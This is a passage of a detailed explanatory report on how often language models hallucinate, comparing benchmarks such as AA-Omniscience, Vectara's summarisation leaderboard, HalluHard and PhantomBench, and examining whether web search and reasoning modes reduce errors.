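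Small changes in scores between dates may have nothing to do with the models. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 13 to 16 between its first results and March, and Grok 4's accuracy rose from 39% to 41%. The company replaced the grader model during the first half of 2026 and again in August, which may explain some of these changes.

### The new questions of October 2026

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

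Removing easy questions can lower a score a great deal. Suppose a model gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right, gets 1,200 wrong and abstains on the rest, for a net score of 40. If testers remove 1,500 of the questions it got right, its score falls to 20. Its Omniscience rate stays at 50%, because that rate ignores correct answers. (In practice, the new and corrected questions can change the rate too.)

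Claude Fable 5.1 instead rose from 43 on the old version to 46 on the new one. The top score also rose, from 44 in September to 54 on 1 November, but those two scores are not directly comparable because both the leading model and the questions had changed.

Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 1 November, with a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Fable 5.1 had 46. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest Omniscience rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

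Those figures are enough to work out Carbon's accuracy and to set an upper limit on Argon's. If c is accuracy and r is the Omniscience rate, the net score (as a fraction) is c − r(1 − c), so

c = (net score + r) / (1 + r)

For Carbon, this gives (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. Argon's net score was not among the three highest, so it was at most 46, which means its accuracy was at most (0.46 + 0.04) / 1.04, or about 48%.

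| Model, 1 November 2026 | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Omniscience rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 2–4% | at least 50% | 4% | at most 46 |

Argon's Omniscience rate was 4% because it often abstained. It failed to give a fully correct answer to at least 52% of the questions, and in about 96% of those cases it abstained or gave a partial answer. If its accuracy was 48% and it had instead guessed on the other 52% of the questions, with one guess in ten correct, it would have got about 53% of the questions right and 47% wrong. Its Omniscience rate would have been 100%, and its net score about 6.

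If Argon's accuracy was close to the 48% limit, it gave more than 20 correct answers for every wrong one. It must have been good at identifying the questions it could answer, because a model that abstained on half the questions at random would lose half its correct answers along with half its wrong ones.

Excluding partial answers, about 7% of Carbon's answers were wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable 5.1's. Argon's figure would be about 4% if its accuracy was at the upper limit, and higher if its accuracy was lower. Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of the three, but per hundred questions it gave only about nine more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones.

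Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2%, citing a benchmark update of 7 November. But Artificial Analysis had published a rate of 11% for Carbon six days earlier, and 4.2% is close to the figure for Argon. Voss may have confused the two models, although Artificial Analysis could also have revised its results in between. Voss adds that the model had the lowest rate among those that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If this describes Argon, Argon's accuracy was between 45% and 48%.

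For Argon, a rate of 4.2% would mean that it answered a little over 2% of all questions wrong. Another report, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers and gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Both figures can't be correct under that definition, because they add up to 142%.

### Differences between subjects

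No model led in every subject. At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a lighter model from the same company as Grok 4, ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but only sixteenth overall. A hospital and a law firm using these results might reasonably have chosen different models.

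Jackson and colleagues normalise the scores within each domain, so the best model gets the top mark whether it answered most of the questions correctly or only a few. These rankings therefore don't show which subjects are hardest for models in general.

Results for narrower topics are much less precise. Version 1.1 averages about 71 questions per topic, so a model with 50% accuracy on a topic has a margin of sampling error of almost 12 percentage points either way. Jackson and colleagues also warn against using the 600 questions they originally published to compare domains, because the sample is too small.

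### Larger models know more, but also guess more

Among models whose developers disclose their size, larger ones generally answer more questions correctly, but they aren't always more reliable. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family because it guessed less often when it didn't know the answer. NVIDIA's far smaller Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also outscored models of similar or greater size.

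Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family allows a closer comparison because its models belong to the same generation. The accuracy and Omniscience rates below come from the March 2026 results of Jackson and colleagues, and the other two columns are derived from them. For models with two settings, the table uses the reasoning setting.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Omniscience rate | Net score |
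|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 36% | 37% | −35 |
| 4 | 13% | 70% | 80% | −57 |
| 9 | 15% | 70% | 82% | −56 |
| 27 | 21% | 63% | 80% | −42 |
| 122 | 25% | 64% | 85% | −40 |
| 397 | 31% | 61% | 89% | −30 |

The 397-billion-parameter model answered more than twice as many questions correctly as the 4-billion-parameter model, but its overall error rate was only about eight percentage points lower. More than half of the increase in correct answers came with a drop in abstentions and partial answers, not in wrong answers. The larger model still gave about two wrong answers for every correct one.

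The smallest model answered almost no questions correctly, but it had the second-highest net score in the table, after the largest model, because it gave far fewer wrong answers. A very weak model can top a ranking by Omniscience rate for the same reason. In September, Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate of any model, 1%. Other models with about a billion parameters had accuracies of roughly 4% to 7% in the March results. If MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy was similar, it must have abstained or given a partial answer on more than nine questions in ten.

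## How often are models wrong when they have a document or web search?

A model that can look things up gets most short questions right. In the runs that Kalai and colleagues published, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory. With web search, GPT-5's reasoning version has reached 95.1%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites that score as a sign that the test is nearly saturated. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, which leaves very little room for improvement.

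Search has this effect because a model answering from memory must have learned the fact in training, and it probably hasn't learned a birthday that appeared there once or never. If the birthday is in a document the model has been given, it only has to copy the date. The pretraining theorems about unseen facts don't apply to text the model can read as it answers.

A model that has a document can still add a detail from memory, merge two facts, draw a conclusion the text doesn't support, or credit a statement to the wrong source. If it has to search, it must also find the right page. These errors are rare when the answer is one name or date, but much more common when the model has to write a summary or a long answer with citations.

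### Vectara's summarisation test

The simplest way to test for grounding errors is to give a model an article and ask for a summary. Vectara has run this test since 2023. The company sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question.

Vectara's instructions tell the model to use only the information in the passage, to make no inferences, and to keep the summary under 20% of the passage's length. If the model can't summarise the passage, it should reply with a set sentence saying so. A classifier called HHEM then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. (The classifier makes mistakes of its own.)

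The published rate is a per-response rate, the share of summaries that fail. It excludes articles the model declined to summarise, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the difficult ones. For this reason, Vectara also publishes an answer rate, the share of articles the model did summarise. Its main chart includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95%.

The original test used 1,000 articles. By 2025 the best models scored so similarly on it that the ranking no longer meant much, and late that year Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, which it keeps private. They cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. Roughly half are what Vectara calls low complexity, such as a first-person news article about panic attacks. The rest are harder, such as a page from a chip's technical manual explaining which pins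 determine how it starts up.

Rates rose sharply when Vectara reran existing models on its new articles, as the company had intended. GPT-5's rate went from the 1.4% that TechRadar reported on the old articles to above 10% on the new ones, at least seven times as high. Vectara also reworded the instructions, so the articles may not account for the whole increase. They probably account for most of it, since models did consistently worse on the complex articles and generally worse on the long ones.

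| Model | Share of summaries with a hallucination, new articles |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate of all. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out and was about to take the lead on AA-Omniscience, didn't make the top 25. So a model that knows a great deal isn't necessarily good at sticking to a text. (Vectara classes Gemini 3 Pro and the five models above 10% as reasoning models.)

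Some of the increase with length may occur because longer summaries contain more claims, even if each claim is no more likely to be wrong. The 20% limit allows a longer summary for a longer article. If each claim independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with ten claims has about a 5% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 40 claims has about an 18% chance.

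People ask models for more than summaries of documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper about Vectara's work, describes a second leaderboard that also tests question answering and turning structured data into prose. This leaderboard replaces the classifier with a language model that uses examples of hallucinations labelled by people.

### Grounding and search in Google's FACTS suite

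Besides the memory test FACTS Parametric, Google's FACTS suite tests how accurately models answer from a supplied document and with web search. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a model's overall FACTS score is its average accuracy across the suite's four tests, on public and private questions. Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, holds the private questions and runs the models.

The overall score is a poor guide for anyone who needs only one of these abilities. If two tests carried equal weight, a model that scored 90% with search and 50% from memory would have the same average as one that scored 70% on both. A law firm that wants contracts summarised should look at the grounding score alone. The overall score also measures accuracy, so it doesn't separate false statements from abstentions.

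Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concludes that search tools help, but it points out that Google both wrote the test and made the top-scoring model. It credits the researchers with using private questions, which make it harder to train for the test, and with running searches through Brave, a search engine that Google doesn't own. It also cautions that journalists work under time pressure and with messier material than a benchmark uses.

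### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues released the HalluHard benchmark in February 2026 because they thought existing tests had become too easy. Models with search were scoring close to the maximum on SimpleQA. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% even without search.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of commercial legal research tools. One is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault said the night before the assault that he was leaving to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published no later than 2023, half of them with between 5 and 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. Fan and colleagues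 chose older papers so that the models would probably have seen them in training. The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those from Britain's NICE.

After the model's first answer, a second language model plays the user and generates two natural follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, for three turns in all. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

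For law, research and medicine, the checking works roughly as a conscientious editor would:

1. A language model picks out individual claims that come with a citation. Fan and colleagues sample five from each answer.
2. A search program looks for the cited source, refining its queries for up to five rounds. It can open whole web pages and PDFs. An older and widely used checker, SAFE, sees only the snippets that a search engine returns.
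3. A grader model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the source exists as cited (the reference check) and whether it supports the claim (the content check).

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The citation was correct, but the claim failed the content check because the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

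In law, a citation fails if any detail in it is wrong, including the year or the page number, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. If a model correctly describes the ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* but gives the wrong volume of the law reports, the test counts that as a hallucination. Statements without a citation and admissions of uncertainty don't count either way. A rate of 30% therefore means that three in ten cited claims failed this check, not that three in ten sentences were false.

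The content check is harder to automate than the reference check. Two postgraduates each spent about ten hours judging more than 120 claims from the research questions. On references, the automated grader matched their agreed verdicts 97.0% of the time, and they agreed with each other 93.5% of the time. On content, those figures were 87.9% and 92.5%.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the grader checks the whole answer for invented code, such as an instruction to install a package that doesn't exist or a call to `read_jsonl` in pandas, a data-analysis library that has no such function. An answer fails if it contains even one invention.

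### What search fixed, and what it didn't

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
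| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average is odd because it combines per-claim rates for three subjects with a per-response rate for programming. It also hides how unevenly search helped. Search cut Claude's rate by more than 50 percentage points in research and medicine and by 12 in law. In programming, Claude's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2 invented code half as often with search, but its error rate in law did not improve.

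The rates without search are very high because citing sources from memory is extremely hard. The model must recall each source's title, authors and year as well as what it says, and a paper with ten citations appears rarely in the training data. With search, the model can copy the title and authors from a web page.

The next table separates the two checks for the research questions to show where the improvement came from. Its last column is the share of claims that cited a real source but failed the other check, calculated by subtracting the share that failed the reference check from the overall hallucination rate.

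| Research questions | Failed reference check | Failed content check | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 47% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 46% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. Claims that misreported a real source fell by half for Claude but remained at nearly half of everything GPT-5.2 cited. Among real sources alone, both models improved. The share that failed to support the claim fell from about 74% to 24% for Claude and from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2, which cited many more real sources with search.

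Search changes the kind of error users need to look for. With search switched on, about three-quarters of Claude's remaining failures on the research questions, and almost nine-tenths of GPT-5.2's, cited a real paper that doesn't contain the claim. These errors take much longer to catch than invented papers, because a quick search will show that the paper exists.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differed partly because they cited different kinds of sources. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are ordinary web pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links their searches returned. If this explanation is right, some of Claude's advantage came from choosing sources it could read, not from reading them more faithfully. That is a sensible choice for an assistant, but it is less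 useful to a researcher who needs the original paper.

Each model used its own company's search tool at the default settings, so the comparison also reflects differences between the search tools. Gemini 3 Pro and the open models have results only without search, because Gemini's search returned links that the grader couldn't open and the open models had no built-in search.

All of the models came out between August and December 2025, so these rates are for an earlier generation than the assistants of late 2026. Rates fell within that generation. With no search and no reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 71.8%, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, averaged 58.8%. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-5-nano averaged 85.1%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 79.5%, compared with 60.0% for Opus.

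### How errors carry over between turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model's own earlier answers, which it receives at each turn with the rest of the conversation. Nothing in that text marks the false parts, so a model that invented a legal case in its first answer may cite it again.

On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references in later turns, or about 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or about 4%, and most of the other models repeated less than 10% of theirs.

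Those numbers seem too small to explain the whole trend. If a model repeats only 4% of its bad references, most of the errors in its later answers must be new ones. The follow-up questions may be partly responsible. In law, the simulated user is told to ask a question that builds on the conversation and is "specific and focused" on precedents, cases or principles, so later questions may require more obscure details. They may also be about something the model has just made up.

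Programming conversations support this reading. Their rate fell over the three turns, even though the models could still see their earlier mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a single function or a slow query, which left less room for invention. So the length of a conversation is probably not what matters most, since a long one can get easier or harder depending on how the questions change.

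### Why obscure subjects are worse than invented ones

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models struggled more with questions about real but little-known artworks and papers than with questions about invented ones, where they were more likely to abstain. Some questions asked for details of real works, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6* by the painter Abir Karmakar, or the identifier of a paper on blood plasma donors that had six citations. Others used the same wording to ask about works the researchers had made up, such as *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by "Aisha K. Belmonte".

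Because the wording was the same, the difference must come from the information the models had about the subject. Fan and colleagues hypothesise that an invented work has left no consistent trace in the training data, so the model can detect that it has no information about it. A little-known painting has left a few traces, so the model has some information about the artist but none about the dimensions, and a guess has some chance of being right. This fits the finding by Anthropic's researchers that a familiar name suppressed the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that would otherwise have led it to decline. Bang and colleagues had also found that models are fairly good at recognising when something doesn't exist.

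The programming results show the same pattern. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its answers about Python, which is extremely common in public code, but in 62.0% of those about Elixir and 63.3% of those about Scala. The languages also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the artwork results.

A test made of invented subjects can make a model look more reliable than it is. A model might decline every question about an imaginary painter and still give the wrong dimensions for a real painting in a local gallery. Users ask far more often about real things, many of them obscure, than about imaginary ones.

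### When the search fails, or the model misreads what it finds

To answer with search, a model has to write a query, choose among the results, open a page, find the relevant passage and report it accurately. It can make a mistake at any step, and better retrieval doesn't prevent mistakes in the last one.

Let h be the probability that the search puts a page containing the answer in front of the model. Let m be the probability that the model misreports such a page, and g the probability that it states something false when it has no such page. Its overall error rate is then

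h × m + (1 − h) × g

Suppose the search succeeds 90% of the time, the model misreports 5% of the pages it finds, and it makes a false statement in 60% of the cases where the search fails. The error rate is 4.5% + 6%, or 10.5%. A model that read perfectly would still be wrong 6% of the time, and a perfect search engine would still leave an error rate of 5%. (The numbers are invented.)

Retrieval can fail because the answer isn't online, or because it is in a PDF that the model can't open or a table on page 40 that the search engine's snippet doesn't show. The model then has only its memory, and facts that are hard to find are often ones it never learned properly, so it should abstain. If the model in the example always did so when retrieval failed, its error rate would fall from 10.5% to 4.5% without any improvement in the search.

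The content check in HalluHard detects misreading, where the model finds a suitable source but slightly overstates what it contains or fills in a detail that papers of that kind usually contain. Fan and colleagues consider misreading easier to fix than errors about obscure facts, because a model can spend longer on an answer and read the whole document before citing it. They expect obscure facts to remain difficult because new ones keep appearing.

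A model can also be wrong because it faithfully reports a page that is wrong or out of date. A summary that repeats an article's mistake still passes Vectara's test, and a false claim passes HalluHard's content check if the cited source supports it.

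## Do reasoning models hallucinate more than standard models?

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that hallucinated far more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. The first two rows of this table come from the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), and the other two follow from them.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
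|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong (the published hallucination rate) | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Error rate when answering | 25% | 36% | 57% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that both published rates are shares of all questions. OpenAI's wording is unclear on this, but o3's two rates on SimpleQA add up to 100%, which fits the assumption.

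OpenAI attributed o4-mini's errors to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. The results for o3 were harder to explain, because it gave more correct answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more of both accurate and inaccurate claims, but said that finding the cause would take more research.

The rates fit that observation. Per hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the questions o1 answered, it got about 41% of the extra questions right, compared with 75% of the others. That gap would be expected if o1 had abstained on the hardest questions. So o3 abstained much less often, but it may have been no worse than o1 at answering any given question. The two models were closer on SimpleQA, where o1 rarely abstained. There,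 o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, and o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong.

PersonQA can't show whether reasoning causes hallucination, because all three models are reasoning models. They also differ in size and training, and any of these differences could have changed the error rate. A better comparison uses one model with reasoning switched on and off.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Jackson and colleagues tested many models in both standard and reasoning modes on AA-Omniscience, the test of specialist knowledge recalled from memory. The table shows some of their March 2026 results, with the standard figure first and the reasoning figure second. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and the error rate when answering excludes partial answers.

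| Model | Omniscience rate | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 90.2% → 51.3% | 29% → 38% | 64% → 32% | 69% → 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 65.9% → 46.1% | 38% → 40% | 41% → 28% | 52% → 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.0% → 61.3% | 45% → 46% | 42% → 33% | 48% → 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.5% → 81.7% | 24% → 33% | 71% → 54% | 75% → 62% |
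| GLM-5 | 43.9% → 34.0% | 23% → 27% | 34% → 25% | 60% → 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% → 92.2% | 46% → 54% | 49% → 42% | 52% → 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.9% → 64.6% | 23% → 34% | 37% → 42% | 62% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 60.8% → 79.7% | 29% → 44% | 43% → 45% | 59% → 51% |
| GLM-4.6 | 66.1% → 95.0% | 21% → 27% | 52% → 69% | 72% → 72% |

Reasoning lowered the Omniscience rate of the first five models and raised it for the other four. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave nine more correct answers per hundred questions, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on 30% of the questions instead of 7%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy hardly changed, and nearly all of its improvement came from answering fewer questions.

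GPT-5.2's Omniscience rate rose by 19 percentage points, mostly because its accuracy improved. Its overall error rate rose by less than two points, and if it had stayed at 43%, the Omniscience rate would still have risen to about 77%. Gemini 3 Flash's Omniscience rate rose even though it gave fewer wrong answers.

GLM-4.6 did get worse with reasoning, giving 17 more wrong answers per hundred questions and seven more correct ones. This was because it abstained less often, attempting about 96% of the questions with reasoning, compared with 73% without. Its error rate when answering stayed at 72%.

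With reasoning switched on, the error rate when answering fell or stayed the same in all nine pairs, so a user who accepts every answer would have done at least as well. But GLM-4.6 would have been worse with reasoning than without it for anyone who relies on the model to say when it doesn't know.

The full results look similar to those for the nine models selected here. They include roughly fifty pairs, counting each model once at its highest listed reasoning setting. With reasoning, accuracy rose in about nine in ten pairs, the overall error rate fell in almost two-thirds, and the Omniscience rate fell in a little over half.

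### More effort is not always better

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do. Jackson and colleagues ran several OpenAI models at more than one setting, and the shares of correct and wrong answers below follow from their results. (GPT-5's "minimal" setting involves very little reasoning, but it isn't the same as none.)

| Model and settings | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: none → medium → extra high | 29% → 38% → 44% | 43% → 38% → 45% |
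| GPT-5: minimal → medium → high | 28% → 39% → 41% | 62% → 49% → 49% |
| GPT-5 mini: minimal → medium → high | 18% → 22% → 24% | 72% → 33% → 41% |

All three models gave more correct answers and made fewer errors at medium effort than at the lowest setting. Above medium, correct answers rose again, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini also made more errors. From medium to high effort, GPT-5 mini gave about two more correct answers and eight more wrong ones per hundred questions.

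The result of comparing a model with and without reasoning depends on which reasoning setting the testers choose. At medium effort, GPT-5.2's Omniscience rate was 60.6%, almost the same as without reasoning. A comparison using only the extra-high setting would suggest that reasoning had made the model much more prone to guess.

### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning on HalluHard, which checks the citations in long answers and checks programming answers for invented code. These are the hallucination rates without web search, first for the standard version of each model and then for the reasoning version.

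| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 52.8% → 46.9% | 46.4% → 33.5% | 56.4% → 55.7% |
| Research | 91.1% → 87.3% | 79.4% → 75.3% | 90.1% → 88.6% |
| Medicine | 92.8% → 83.8% | 72.7% → 74.0% | 89.0% → 88.1% |
| Programming | 50.3% → 41.2% | 36.8% → 32.2% | 67.8% → 74.6% |
| Average | 71.8% → 64.8% | 58.8% → 53.8% | 75.8% → 76.8% |

Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rates of the two OpenAI models, though it lowered GPT-5.2's far less than web search did. DeepSeek's average rose slightly, but only because its rate in programming rose. Its rates in the other three subjects fell by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

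More reasoning effort didn't reliably reduce errors on the legal questions either. GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting from low to high.

Claude made more errors at high effort than at low effort, even though its error rate stayed steady. Many low-effort answers contained fewer than the five claims that HalluHard samples, so there were fewer claims to check. About 547 of 1,184 claims failed at low effort, compared with about 651 of 1,454 at high effort. The high-effort answers contained more supported claims and more unsupported ones, much as o3's did on PersonQA.

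### Summaries and instructions

The evidence on summarising is weaker because Vectara compares different models, not one model in two settings. In its results for the new articles, the closest match is between DeepSeek's V3.2 and R1. V3.2 was not far behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whereas R1 had a hallucination rate above 10%, like several other reasoning models. But R1 is older than V3.2, which may explain some of the gap.

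Reasoning models had not shown unusually high hallucination rates on the old, easier articles. In Vectara's April 2025 results, o3-mini at its high setting had a hallucination rate of 0.8%, compared with 0.7% for the leading model and 1.2% for GPT-4.5, a standard model. So if reasoning does harm summaries, the effect may appear mainly with long or difficult documents. Testing this properly would require running the same model with and without reasoning on both sets of articles.

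A study from the University of Hong Kong does include matched pairs. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, tested models in a Chinese-language context. There were 37 in all: 20 general-purpose models, 15 reasoning models and two unified systems. Each model received two scores, for which higher is better:

- The factual score covers questions that require the model to retrieve information, identify false facts or notice a contradictory premise.
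- The faithfulness score covers consistency with the user's instructions and with the supplied context. It penalises omitted requirements and formatting errors as well as unsupported statements, so it is broader than a test of grounding errors.

Four models appear both with and without reasoning in the scores from HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*.

| Model, standard → reasoning | Factual score | Faithfulness score | Final score |
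|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 64 → 73 | 96 → 92 | 80 → 83 |
| Qwen 3 | 51 → 55 | 76 → 76 | 63 → 65 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 → 60 | 88 → 84 | 73 → 72 |
| Grok 3 | 36 → 29 | 84 → 76 | 60 → 53 |

HKU Business School concluded that reasoning models avoid hallucinations better than general-purpose ones, and named three examples. Two of these, the reasoning versions of Claude 4 Opus and Qwen 3, had higher final scores than their standard versions. In the other two matched pairs, the reasoning version scored lower, so the matched results don't support the general claim.

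Reasoning raised the factual score in three of the four pairs, but it didn't raise the faithfulness score in any of them. DeepSeek's models follow the same pattern. R1 has a higher factual score than V3 (52 versus 49) but a lower faithfulness score (68 versus 80). This fits Vectara's results. Four pairs are very few, though, and differences of three or four points may be noise.

### Questions about things that don't exist

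A model can't know anything about a made-up festival, so any details it gives must be invented. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, used this idea to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. They built 62,411 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". They also invented a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded anything that appeared in more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, though the search could still have missed a real name.

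They then asked whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. A grader model identified abstentions, and every other response counted as a hallucination. The table gives some of the rates for invented names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
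| DeepSeek-R1 32B (reasoning) | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |

The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked directly whether a thing existed, GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, almost always recognised that it might not. But when asked where the thing was, as if it certainly existed, the same model at low reasoning effort gave an answer four times in five.

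Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than standard models. Their results are weak evidence that reasoning was responsible, because they didn't test the same model with reasoning on and off. The standard models also varied widely, and one of them, Gemma, did worse than either reasoning model on every type of question in the table.

GPT-OSS hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on all four types of question, for invented terms as well as names. However, at medium effort the model often ran out of space before giving a final answer. The researchers left those responses out, so the completed ones may have been to easier questions.

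On this test, Llama 3.1 8B was among the most reliable models at declining questions about invented subjects, but it also tended to decline questions about real ones. The researchers also inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17% contained false or invented information about a related subject.

The only matched comparison of abstention comes from Fan and colleagues, who asked 350 short questions about obscure and invented subjects. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning, particularly on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's model abstained less often. Kirichenko and others (2025) had earlier found that reasoning reduces abstention, but Fan and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model.

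Jung and Gonen also suggest using invented subjects as a stand-in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject set, the abstention rate on invented subjects correlated at 0.76 with the rate on rare subjects, but only at 0.32 with the rate on common ones. This is consistent with the finding that models do worse on rare subjects than on invented ones, because the models that abstain most on invented subjects may also abstain most on rare ones, even if all of them abstain less when the subject is real.

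### Worlds with exactly checkable answers

Reasoning had its most dramatic successes in *HalluWorld*, where a program knows the complete state of each environment and checks every answer. The benchmark has three parts:

- In the grid, a model reads descriptions of rooms and answers 839 questions about what is there, what has changed and what will happen next. Some rooms contain spreading fire or floodwater, and some have notice boards that contradict what the model can observe.
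- In chess, it sees a position from a real puzzle after 14 further random moves. It might have to say whether a piece is defended or whether a move would give check. For some questions the board is missing, and the model must work out the position from a long list of moves.
- In the terminal, it reads a long log of commands from a software task and answers questions about the files and programs involved. Some questions have no answer in the log, so the right response is that the model can't tell.

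These are the hallucination rates for models tested both ways. The terminal rates are 100% minus the published accuracy, and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is at its maximum effort.

| Environment | Model | Standard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Grid | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Chess | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.9% | 22.4% |
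| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.1% |
| Terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 13.8% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 went from getting almost half the chess questions wrong to getting nearly all of them right. But the comparison favours reasoning models. By default, models had 256 tokens for an answer, and reasoning models had about 16,000 more to work with, so standard models had little room to work through a position step by step. For the terminal test, the researchers describe the gap between reasoning and standard models as an upper bound on the true difference in ability.

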